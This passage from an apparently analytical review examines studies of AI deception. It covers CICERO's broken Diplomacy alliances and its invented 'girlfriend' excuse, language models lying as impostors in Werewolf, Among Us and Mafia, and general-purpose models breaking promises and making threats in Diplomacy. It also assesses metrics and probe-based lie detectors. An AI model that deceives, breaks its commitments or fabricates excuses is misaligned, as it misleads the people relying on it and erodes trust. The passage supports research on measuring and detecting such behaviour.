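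The word "premeditated" also implies that CICERO befriended England in order to attack it. The planner never set such a goal, because it chose moves one turn at a time and did not plan a series of messages. Its behavior could still look similar to England, because it picked the plausible English move that would help CICERO most and had the language model write messages based on that move. That move might well be to leave the North Sea undefended.

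### Broken agreements and an invented girlfriend

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.

A change of plan explains these cases well. An agreement to stay out of a zone doesn't restrict CICERO on a turn when it doesn't want to enter. Once it expects even slightly more points from attacking, the earlier agreement has almost no influence on its choice of move. Breaking the agreement was betrayal even if the original messages matched CICERO's plans, but CICERO was deceptive only if an agreement was false from the start or if it kept up a pretence after changing its plan.

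When Russia's player asked CICERO why it had attacked, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to make easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. The language model most likely produced the sort of excuse a person would give, rather than a report of CICERO's reasoning, because it received only the planner's moves and not the calculation behind them. The excuse could still have been correct, since the planner had estimated what Russia might do. Bakhtin and colleagues list CICERO's explanations of its own actions among the things that intents could not properly control, and they had trained one of their classifiers to catch bad explanations.

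On another occasion, CICERO went offline for ten minutes during a game because its servers failed. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues took this example from Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers, who had published it in 2022.

The answer was plainly false, but imitation is by far the most likely cause. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent personal details because players chat about their lives. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases associated with such inventions, including "timezone" and "internet", but this did not stop the answer about a girlfriend.

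Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. Even if it did, that wouldn't explain why the language model wrote it. An intent contains only moves, so the excuse could not have come from the planner. Meta was responsible for the larger false belief, that everyone in the game was human. The researchers didn't tell players about the AI because they wanted a fair test, and because some players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the AI agent in order to attack it.

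Bakhtin and colleagues had already admitted that CICERO sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. Some of these contradictions served no visible purpose. Brown and colleagues give an example from a test game in which CICERO, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the move as if it had been Italy's idea. Mistakes like this will sometimes help an agent by chance.

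Even so, Lewis's "never" is hard to defend. It holds only if one reads "intentionally" so narrowly that CICERO could abandon a promise within minutes without having intended a betrayal. "Largely honest", however, is a claim about frequency, and a few transcripts chosen because they look bad cannot refute it.

### Counting broken promises

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games, which took more than 200 hours of human play. Two to four people took part in each game, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. Unlike the league's players, these people knew they were facing AI, and they had ten minutes per turn instead of five.

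One of the researchers' two measures of deception compared what players said with what they did. Annotators translated 8,878 snippets of Diplomacy conversation into a notation that a computer can read, and the researchers used most of these to train a program to translate the rest. If a player said they would make a move and it wasn't among their final orders, the program recorded a broken commitment. This covers unannounced changes of plan as well as lies.

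The other way was to ask people to label each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and to say whether they believed each message they received. Wongkamjan and colleagues took this method from a 2020 study by Peskov and colleagues, who used it to build a collection of about 17,000 labelled Diplomacy messages. CICERO could not label its own messages, so the rate of deliberate lying could be calculated only for people.

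To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before any discussion. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a move that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not already planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
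| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

CICERO broke 1.3 commitments per game, nearly the same as the 1.4 a person broke. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than CICERO, and people did break about twice as many commitments per message. But CICERO wrote about 205 messages per game and people about 107. The number of broken commitments per game probably matters more to an ally who has just lost a province than the rate per message.

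The count is also rough. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about half of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. These errors would cancel out in the comparison only if the program interpreted messages from CICERO and people equally accurately. The program also missed false offers of alliance that mentioned no particular move. In one example, a person playing Italy deceived CICERO this way.

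The human labels give a better idea of how common lying is in Diplomacy. People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies, 273 of them sent to CICERO and 45 to other people. These lies made up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to CICERO and 2.0% of those they sent to each other. The lower figure is probably closer to the rate in an ordinary game, though it rests on few lies and on players' willingness to admit them. Even in a game known for treachery, then, players consider most of their messages honest, so a low rate of broken commitments doesn't make CICERO unusual.

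People, however, thought that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were bad at detecting lies. They judged 162 of one another's messages to be lies, and five of them were. Picking 162 messages at random would have found about three lies.

### Strategy and talk

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. With each of the seven powers, CICERO finished with more supply centres on average than people did. As Austria, it averaged 7.9, compared with 1.0 for people.

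CICERO's success rate in persuading people was only half that of people persuading each other. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee (2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, on CICERO's messages: "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before." He added that the messages don't reflect what CICERO is doing. His assessment is harsher than his team's figures, in which CICERO broke a commitment in fewer than one message in 100. But many messages contain no commitment to break, and about half of the snippets that the annotators examined mentioned no move.

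Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO to find out how much its messages mattered. Three copies could send messages and four could not. The three used ordinary English, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent messages about moves gained 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia.

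Meta's own tests suggest that exchanging messages helped CICERO, though their content mattered less. Against six copies of CICERO, a version that sent no messages and ignored incoming ones scored 10.5%, when an equal share would have been 14.3%. Against six agents that imitated people, CICERO scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without. But Brown and colleagues found that the number of messages explained nearly all of this difference. The imitators had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages are usually friends, so they were easy to win over with chatter.

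In the league, where CICERO faced people, conversation made a modest difference. The researchers compared the orders it gave with those it would have given before anyone spoke that turn. Talking raised the number of support moves it successfully coordinated with another player from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The people in those games coordinated 3.5.

This weakens Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped CICERO win the game with the false alliance, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The deception may have helped in that game, but CICERO moved armies and fleets well enough to win many games without it.

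### CICERO and the four tests

CICERO is most informative about whether AI systems deceive without being asked to, because its developers worked to prevent it from lying. Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to build honest ones, which would support the view that deception is a convergent skill.

Saying that CICERO "learned" to deceive is misleading because of how Meta trained it. The planner learned when an attack is worth making through self-play, in games that rewarded high scores and contained no messages. The language model learned only by predicting what people had written, including how they talked to players they might attack. So training never rewarded CICERO for winning with a lie, which would have made it more likely to lie again.

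CICERO's betrayals are better evidence for convergence than its false statements, because they came from a planner that was trying to score points and had found that allies are sometimes worth attacking. But the planner started from human play, and Meta kept it close to human play throughout. The false statements have more to do with training data, as the built-in-incentive reading would predict. The filter that judged messages by their effect is a partial exception, because it favoured whatever words were useful.

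The failure of the honesty measures matters under either reading. They tied CICERO's messages to its moves for the current turn, and raised their consistency with its plan from 83% to 93% before filtering. They did little for conditional promises or promises about later turns, and nothing to make CICERO keep its word once it had a better option. A negotiator can always describe its current plans accurately and still be unreliable, because those plans can change. To fix this, the designers would have had to make CICERO give earlier promises more weight when choosing moves, which would probably have lost it some points.

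Nobody varied CICERO's objective, so its games can't show whether an agent with another goal would have behaved the same way. Nobody varied its incentives either, whereas DeepMind's researchers varied their agents' incentives by having agents punish broken contracts. A public record of broken promises might not have changed CICERO's behaviour much, because the model that valued its positions did not take messages as input.

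The people who played against CICERO faced different incentives with different partners, and they lied to it more than twice as often as to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to a belief that CICERO holds no grudges. If so, the players lied to it more because a lie is more likely to benefit the liar when the other player won't retaliate. They may also have felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

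CICERO was tactically strong against both unsuspecting strangers and people who knew an AI was playing, but by the end of a game the latter could identify it fairly reliably, even if they had never met it before. Nobody could test whether its habits of promising and betraying would carry over to a salary negotiation, because its intents consist of orders to armies and fleets. Researchers can test this kind of transfer only with general-purpose language models, which can play Diplomacy and also do other work.

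## Language models assigned a deceiver's role in Werewolf and Among Us

A general-purpose language model can play a werewolf without any training for the game. Xu and colleagues had models play Werewolf in 2023, and that year Aidan O'Gara tested models in *Hoodwinked*, a similar text game. According to *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), O'Gara found that stronger models deceived more effectively because they were more persuasive in discussion.

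Researchers have since run tens of thousands of these games, and models clearly can mislead other players when their role calls for it. It is harder to establish how often they lie, how much the lies help, and what this implies about the models outside the role. The answers depend heavily on how researchers identify lies.

### Instructions to the deceiver

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared models at Werewolf in Game Arena, using prompts with four parts: the rules, including the model's role and its team's objective; the current state of the game; a log of everything the model had seen and reasoned so far; and a task, such as writing a message or voting. The researchers told models to put the team first because a villager may have to sacrifice itself to expose a werewolf. The same instruction gives a werewolf a reason to sacrifice itself for its partner.

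Some prompts call for deception more openly than others. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) used a small version of Mafia, another name for Werewolf, with a prompt that lists deception among the ways to win and states that the mafia try to mislead the town. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave models only the rules and objectives, whereas an earlier version of the game by Chi and colleagues also supplied personalities and examples. A forum post about the project, also titled *Among Us*, describes the resulting deception as natural because nobody explicitly told the models to lie.

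Detailed advice on how to deceive seems to make little difference. Ahn and colleagues gave some impostors a list of deceptive tactics with worked examples and others just the rules and their role, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups won. Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one that gave the player's name, the name of the game and the other players. Each player still received its private information, including its role. In one of these games, Claude Sonnet 4 played the mafioso, expressed shock at the death of the player it had killed, and said it was questioning the others because it wanted to solve the case.

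The prompt's wording did affect which models deceived well. The models' deception scores under the long and short prompts had a correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Assigning a model the role of impostor is still a request to lie, because an impostor is by definition someone who pretends. Removing the word "deception" from the prompt doesn't change that role.

### One round of Werewolf

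An invented round shows where a researcher could look for deception. Eight models play, and those playing Ivo and Petra are the werewolves. At night they kill Sam, a villager. In the morning Nadia truthfully announces that she is the Seer and that she investigated Ivo and found he is a werewolf.

The model playing Ivo writes in its private reasoning that a plain denial won't be enough and that it should pose as the Seer. Ivo then tells the other players that he is the real Seer, that he investigated Lena and that she is not a werewolf. Lena knows she is not a werewolf, which makes the rest of his story more believable. Ivo, Petra, Lena and one other player vote to exile Nadia, while the remaining three vote for Ivo. The moderator then reveals that Nadia was the Seer.

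Ivo's lie has now failed, but it may still help the werewolves win. If the werewolves kill again that night, the village exiles Ivo the next day, and Petra kills once more, Petra will face two villagers and need only one more mistaken exile to win. If the prompt had included an instruction to survive, the model might have chosen a more cautious lie.

| Evidence of deception | What it shows in this round | What can go wrong |
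|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | A plan to pose as the Seer | A model's stated reasons may not explain its behaviour |
| Public statement, checked against the game log | Ivo is not the Seer | His claim about Lena is true but still misleading |
| Another player's belief | Lena comes to suspect Nadia | Someone has to ask her before and after |
| Vote | A majority exiles Nadia | Players may follow the majority whatever they believe |
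| Result | The werewolves may win | Luck and other skills also affect the result |

Deception here means causing a false belief, so the best evidence would come from asking Lena what she believes before and after Ivo speaks. The main studies rely on other evidence, usually what the players said or how the game ended.

Votes in Game Arena were a poor measure of what players believed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated how precisely players identified their opponents and got about 0.65 for every model, good or bad. Models tended to agree on a target during the discussion and then vote for it. A model that had privately worked out another player's role might also vote for someone else to protect its cover.

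### Vague statements and false ones

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) labeled what players said in 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us to find out what kind of deception they used. Every player was Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. The games had four to eight players, with 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. At each meeting, the surviving players spoke for three rounds and then voted.

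The researchers used Google's Gemini to label the statements. Of those it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, such as saying "I was near Storage earlier" without saying what happened there. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed something relevant. Gemini could not classify the other 6%. The definition of equivocation used here includes misleading by omission, so it would also cover the concealment.

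Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure, with impostors becoming more evasive as suspicion grows. But more ejections also mean more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. The two also found that deceptive speech increased with the total amount of communication, so the length of the game could explain part of the correlation. The percentage of statements that are evasive would be a better measure of pressure.

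In a statistical model of the results, an additional equivocal statement did not change an impostor's odds of winning, and neither falsehoods nor concealment had a reliable effect.

The number of lies may be low partly because Llama 3.2 made few assertions. About 98% of all statements were directives, meaning attempts to get others to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." A proposal like this can mislead, but it is neither true nor false. Only 1.7% of the impostors' statements were mainly assertions, which left them few chances to lie.

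Crewmates' statements also seem to have received deception labels, since Milkowski and Weninger break down the types of deception by role. But a crewmate who says it didn't really see what happened may be telling the truth. Two people labelled a random sample of 50 statements to check Gemini's labels. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Gemini agreed with people 86% of the time. That is reassuring about vague statements, but at a rate of 2.2%, a sample of 50 would contain about one falsehood, which is too few to show how well Gemini recognises lies.

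Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B play 192 games of Among Us in a three-dimensional world, and used a language model to find examples of 23 kinds of deception, 12 of them verbal. Adding up their counts gives 4,492 verbal deceptions, of which about 92% were falsification and just over 1% were equivocation. These proportions are almost the reverse of Milkowski and Weninger's.

Some of the difference comes from how deception was categorized. Ahn and colleagues classify hedged speech as concealment and an impostor's accusation against another player as falsification. Such accusations were the most common verbal deception, with 1,610 examples. But even if all the concealment were counted as equivocation, equivocation would total only about 8%. The models and the rules for speaking also differed.

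Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from lying outright but not from being vague. This could be true of Llama 3.2, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. Taken together, the studies don't support a general claim that language models prefer vagueness to lies.

### Ratings based on winning

Another approach is to ignore what the deceiver says and count how often it wins. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games of Among Us, each with five crewmates and two impostors, and filled the seats at random from 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They then adapted Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every model starts at 1,500. If an impostor's rating is R and the crewmates' average rating is C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

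E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, its new rating is

R + 32 × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 that faces crewmates averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 64%. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't, so it gets little credit for beating weaker opponents. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call this rating Deception Elo. They calculate a similar rating for crewmates, called Detection Elo.

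Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, had much higher Deception Elo than other models. Smaller models and those without such training had Detection Elo comparable to that of the leading models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection. In 400 separate games between two models, Llama 3.3 70B was the better impostor, while the much smaller Phi-4 was the better crewmate.

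If this is right, it is worrying, but the game's design could produce a similar pattern. An impostor makes up half its team and a crewmate only a fifth, so one excellent crewmate affects the result less than one excellent impostor does. Crewmates' ratings could therefore be closer together than impostors' even if models differed as much at detecting lies as at telling them.

Deception Elo and Detection Elo also depend on skills other than deception and detection. Impostors in this version win automatically after 50 steps, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. Tactical skill therefore counts towards Deception Elo, and efficient work on tasks counts towards Detection Elo.

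Later tournaments have found a smaller gap between the roles. Ahn and colleagues had 12 models play 1,152 games in which every model faced every other as impostor and as crewmate. Models' win rates in the two roles correlated at 0.71, so those that won often as impostors usually won often as crewmates. This doesn't prove that good liars are good at detecting lies, because crewmates can win without identifying the impostors. In the same researchers' 192-game experiment, crewmates won 105 games, seven by voting out both impostors and 98 by completing their missions.

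Game Arena's Werewolf has no such tasks, so the village has to identify the werewolves to win. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared eight models from early 2026 over 31,472 games. They estimated each model's contribution in each role separately because werewolves and villagers don't have equal chances of winning. They then gave more weight to the roles and match-ups that best distinguish strong models from weak ones.

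Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest and did well as werewolves and on the village's side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer, which suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. In this game, too, the models that were good at deceiving were mostly good at the other roles, although the ratings measure wins and don't show which werewolves lied or whether anyone believed them.

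Costa and Vicente tried to isolate persuasion by removing almost everything else from the game. Their version, Mini-Mafia, starts after a mafioso has killed one of two villagers and a detective has learned who the mafioso is. The mafioso, the detective and the surviving villager talk for two rounds and then vote to arrest one player. The mafioso and the detective will normally accuse each other, so the villager's vote usually decides the game.

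They propose that the mafioso's chance of winning, p, follows the formula

ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's ability to tell which of them to believe. Suppose the detective is better by 0.6, so m − d = −0.6. The mafioso then has a 35% chance of winning if v = 1, which was also the mafioso's average win rate across all the games, and a 23% chance if v = 2. If v = 0, the villager is guessing and the chance is 50%, however well the mafioso lies.

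The researchers fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models. It predicted the results of combinations they had left out, with a squared error 77% smaller than that of always guessing 50%. All of these combinations had the same model in at least two of the three seats, so the formula's accuracy with three different models is unknown.

In the raw results, a deceiver's success depended heavily on its opponents. As the mafioso, DeepSeek V3.1 won 58 of 100 games when GPT-4.1 Mini played both opponents, but only 20 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini did. As a villager, Grok 3 Mini was the best at detecting the mafioso, with an accuracy of 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, at 50.6%, which is about as good as tossing a coin, so deceiving it required little skill. Speaking last also helped mafiosi, who won 41% of the games in which they did so.

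In one game, Mistral 7B played the mafioso and answered the detective's accusation by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. It later said the dream had nothing to do with the murder. The villager, played by GPT-5 Mini, suspected both players but voted to arrest the detective. The mafioso voted for the villager, which produced a three-way tie, and it lost the random tie-break. If it had voted for the detective, it would have won, and the formula would have credited Mistral 7B with a successful deception.

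These ratings can't show whether deception helps an agent win, because they measure deception by whether the agent wins. Milkowski and Weninger labelled deception and winning separately, so they could test for a connection, and they found none. However, their result applies to one model and depends on Gemini's labels.

### Deceiving without words

An impostor in Among Us can deceive other players without speaking, for example by killing someone, then walking calmly to the next room and pretending to work. To study this, Ahn and colleagues built a version of the game in Minecraft for models that can process images, with two impostors and six crewmates. Two of the researchers reviewed 48 game logs and identified 23 kinds of deception. Eleven of these involve actions instead of words, such as faking a mission, stalking a victim, fleeing after a kill, and leaving a body unreported.

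The models struggled to find their way around. In ten trial games, impostors with only a first-person view killed nobody. One still won because time ran out, another sign that winning may have little to do with deception. For the main experiments, the researchers gave all players a map with everyone's last known position.

Actions are harder to label as deceptive than statements. An impostor walking behind a crewmate might be stalking it or going the same way. Ahn and colleagues therefore had impostors privately write down the purpose of many of their actions, and their judge model used these explanations as evidence. Wongkamjan and colleagues did something similar when they asked people who played against CICERO whether their own messages were lies. The impostors' explanations make the labels more informative if they are accurate, but a model can write a plausible reason without reporting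 how it chose an action, as CICERO's explanations of its own attacks show.

Over the 192 games, killing with no witness around correlated most strongly with winning (0.43), followed by fleeing after a kill (0.41). Accusing someone else correlated weakly with winning (0.16), and giving a false alibi did not correlate with it (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that actions contribute more to winning than words do.

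An impostor wins mainly by killing, and one that kills more also has more opportunities to kill unseen and run away, so the correlation would exist even if secrecy didn't help it win. Secrecy may still help, but showing that would require comparing impostors that killed equally often but differed in how carefully they hid their kills.

Faking missions is a better example of deception, because its only purpose is to make the impostor look like a crewmate. The evidence on whether it helps impostors win is inconsistent. In the 12-model tournament, the three best impostors faked 12.6 missions per game, compared with 1.9 for three of the weakest. Yet in the 192-game experiment, faking missions correlated slightly negatively with winning (−0.07). Perhaps the best models fake more missions but win more for other reasons. The difference in the tournament could also be chance, since it comes from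 only six models.

Models that won often as impostor used different kinds of deception. Gemini 3 Flash won 71% of its games as impostor, and about 40% of its labelled deceptions were attempts to blend in with the crew. Kimi K2.5 won 67% and relied more on false statements, which made up 43% of its deceptions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had an even higher share of false statements, 51%, and won only 47% of its games.

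The software around a model also affected the results. When GPT-4.1-mini controlled every player, changing how the crewmates remembered events and planned their moves cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. The impostors' model and role stayed the same, so a win rate measured with one set-up is weak evidence of how well the model would deceive in another.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they call deception may just be competent play. They say they measured deception within a game, and they leave open whether it would carry over to ordinary interaction with people.

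### The same models as crewmates

Language models often say things that aren't true, so an impostor's false statement might just be a mistake. The most useful check is what the same models say as crewmates. In the 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini score each player's output from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception. Crewmates almost never lied, while impostors often did, although they sometimes told the truth to gain trust.

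A data note in *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports the same difference for a larger group of models. Crewmates lied too rarely on their own to provide the examples the researchers wanted, so all 1,616 examples of crewmates lying came from models instructed to assert a particular falsehood.

The models lie when their role makes lying useful and mostly tell the truth when it doesn't. This contrast is good evidence that impostors' lies are not random errors or a general habit of dishonesty. The contrast is less helpful for choosing between the convergent-skill and built-in-incentive readings, since it is expected under both. Changing a player from crewmate to impostor changes its objective, its incentives and the wording of its prompt together.

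Crewmates and impostors differ much more in honesty than in how they sound. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, 99.3% of crewmates' statements and 98.1% of impostors' were directives. Impostors made assertions about three times as often as crewmates, but assertions were rare in both roles, so a listener could hardly identify an impostor by its style.

The contrast also complicates attempts to detect lies from the model's internal computations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The numbers came from the middle of Phi-4's 40 layers. They trained some probes on factual questions that Phi-4 answered while instructed to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and others on an existing collection of contrasting examples. None of the training data came from Among Us.

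The researchers measured performance by the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive output a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would get 0.5. On Among Us games, the probes trained on the existing collection scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. Probes trained on pretended dishonesty also scored above 0.95, even when applied to the statement without the reasoning behind it.

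These are excellent scores, but it isn't clear what the probes detected. Almost all the deceptive outputs came from impostors and almost all the honest ones from crewmates, so a probe that detected when Phi-4 was playing an impostor would score nearly as well as one that detected deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the two labels are very closely related. Honest statements by impostors and lies by crewmates would help to distinguish the two kinds of probe, but crewmates hardly ever lie in ordinary play.

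The researchers also examined features, which are patterns inside Llama 3.3 that another program had extracted and labelled. A feature labelled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.97. But a feature can be a good sign of deception without controlling it. When the researchers strengthened or weakened such features to make impostors more honest, small changes had no effect and large ones made the model produce nonsense.

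### Playing a part

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. Its training text includes many kinds of characters, and the conversation so far determines which kind it plays. On this interpretation, lying as a werewolf is no more evidence that a model is dishonest than playing Iago is evidence that an actor is.

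Several findings fit this explanation well. Models given an honest role mostly don't lie. A 12-word prompt and a private note about its role were enough to make a model playing a mafioso feign shock. Costa and Vicente also found that accused mafiosi almost always responded by accusing someone else, whether or not it worked, as characters in a mafia story would. Probes trained on a model pretending to be dishonest also worked on impostors, which suggests that pretending to be dishonest and playing an impostor have something in common inside the model.

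None of these findings is decisive. Accusing the detective is also sensible strategy in Mini-Mafia, since the mafioso needs the villager's vote. And if pretending to lie and actually lying involve similar processing, the probes would work in either case, so we couldn't infer from their success which one is happening.

A more basic reply is that a skill used in a role is still a skill. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to remove an appendix, but a model can't play a werewolf successfully without making statements that mislead the other players, and those statements would be just as misleading outside a game. Shanahan and his colleagues accept that someone who loses money to a chatbot is not much comforted to learn that it was only playing a fraudster.

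These games may overstate the models' skill at deception. The listeners were other language models, some of them barely better than chance at deciding whom to believe, and players could not check most claims. A model that wins 60% of its games under these conditions might persuade very few people in a dispute where records exist.

Being skilled at deception is also different from being inclined to deceive, as Thorstad's objection to the convergence thesis implies. Assigning a model the werewolf role can't test its inclination, because refusing to deceive would mean refusing to play. For the same reason, the fact that the deception is role-play doesn't protect anyone when a person assigns the role, as a criminal might by telling a model to pose as a bank employee.

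Even in these games, players cast as honest sometimes have a reason to lie. In Among Us, a crewmate under false suspicion, with no witness to its movements, could save itself by inventing one. In Werewolf, a villager could claim to be the Seer so that the werewolves attack it instead of the real Seer. If lying is a convergent skill that models also tend to use, players cast as honest should lie more often when it would help. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have released their game logs, so researchers could look for these cases without running new games.

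## Language models in games that assign no deceiver

In Diplomacy, all players have the same goal, and the rules don't require anyone to lie. A model that misleads an ally has chosen deception over other ways to win, so its lies are better evidence of its inclinations than those of a model assigned the werewolf role in Werewolf. The same is true of a model that sells a house or bargains over hats and books. Researchers have found many broken promises and misleading statements in such settings, but it is often hard to tell a lie from a change of plan or a mistake.

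### General-purpose models at Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations. The software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves for each unit. The models then exchange private and public messages over three rounds and submit their orders. Unlike CICERO, the models have no special training in the game and no separate planner.

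In the main comparison, each tested model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games ended by the game year 1925. The paper gives the number of tested models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and an appendix lists scores for 12. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 scored highest.

An earlier version, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), reproduces the prompts. The main prompt set the goal of "world domination" through control of 18 supply centres and told the model to "expand aggressively". The prompt for orders added that fewer than 18 centres was not enough, which rules out the shared draw that the real game allows. Neither prompt mentioned lying. But after negotiating, each model had to write a private summary of the moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to make them, which reminded it every turn that it could break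 its word. Duffy and colleagues describe their prompts as minimal, to avoid biasing the models. That description is fair with regard to deception, but the prompts did push the models towards aggression.

### What counted as a betrayal

Researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared this promise with France's next orders. It counted a betrayal if France attacked a player it had promised peace or failed to give help it had promised.

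On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
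| Support | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have an emergent understanding of strategic cost, because they keep the promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises to act are harder to keep than promises not to. To support an ally's attack, a model has to name the right units and provinces in the right format. General-purpose models rarely gave support orders, and those they gave were often invalid. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which many models did anyway. Under the ordinary prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time.

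The counting method probably inflated the rates as well. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a suggestion that the other player turned down could count as a broken promise. To check reliability, they compared three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings on 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time, about halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so this check can't replace a comparison with human judgements.

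The differences between models are more convincing. Kimi-K2 broke its defence and neutrality promises, which are mostly promises not to attack, more than twice as often as Gemini. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of the gap, because it would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini.

The paper lists scheming among the behaviours that emerged, but it gives no count. Researchers could use the private summaries to count promises that the model had already decided to break when it made them, which are much clearer cases of deception than promises it abandoned later.

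### Allies and stronger neighbours

After each round of talks, the models rated their relations with every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Most ratings were neutral at the start and moved towards the extremes as the game went on, so the models came to see some players as allies. Except for Claude Opus 4, models that gained supply centres increasingly rated the others as enemies, while the others' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. This shift makes strategic sense because only one player can win outright. But the ratings are only what the models reported, on a scale that already included the word "ally".

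One comparison suggests that alliances can hold a model back. Even with a large army, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these relationships kept it from taking their territory, so they reran the games without negotiation. In those games, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. When the models could negotiate, their scores had differed by only 0.65, which could easily be chance. The result fits the researchers' explanation, but negotiation might instead have helped Kimi-K2, which was good at making threats.

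*Democratizing Diplomacy* describes two games in which Kimi-K2 made threats. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and told Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to choose between war and "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy met France's demands, and France invaded about a year and a half later. Kimi-K2 noted in its diary that an army in Tuscany was well placed to move on Rome. In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and agreed to give Constantinople, which it could have defended, to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire. Russia took Constantinople and kept attacking. Shortly before being eliminated, Turkey accepted Russia's terms and passed on intelligence about Italy.

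The paper concludes that Kimi-K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That may be true, but Kimi-K2 also played a different country and held a different position on the board in each of these two games. In the first game, the diary gives a reason for France's attack but doesn't show that France was already planning it when it offered peace.

### Changing the Diplomacy prompt

Duffy and colleagues also tried three increasingly aggressive prompts. In the last, they told the models that holding position meant a "0% win rate" and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small then held position 24.1% of the time, down from 58.9%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten instead of three. Wording clearly affects how these models play, but the researchers didn't report how many promises the models broke under the aggressive prompts, so the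 results don't show whether pressure to win also produces betrayal.

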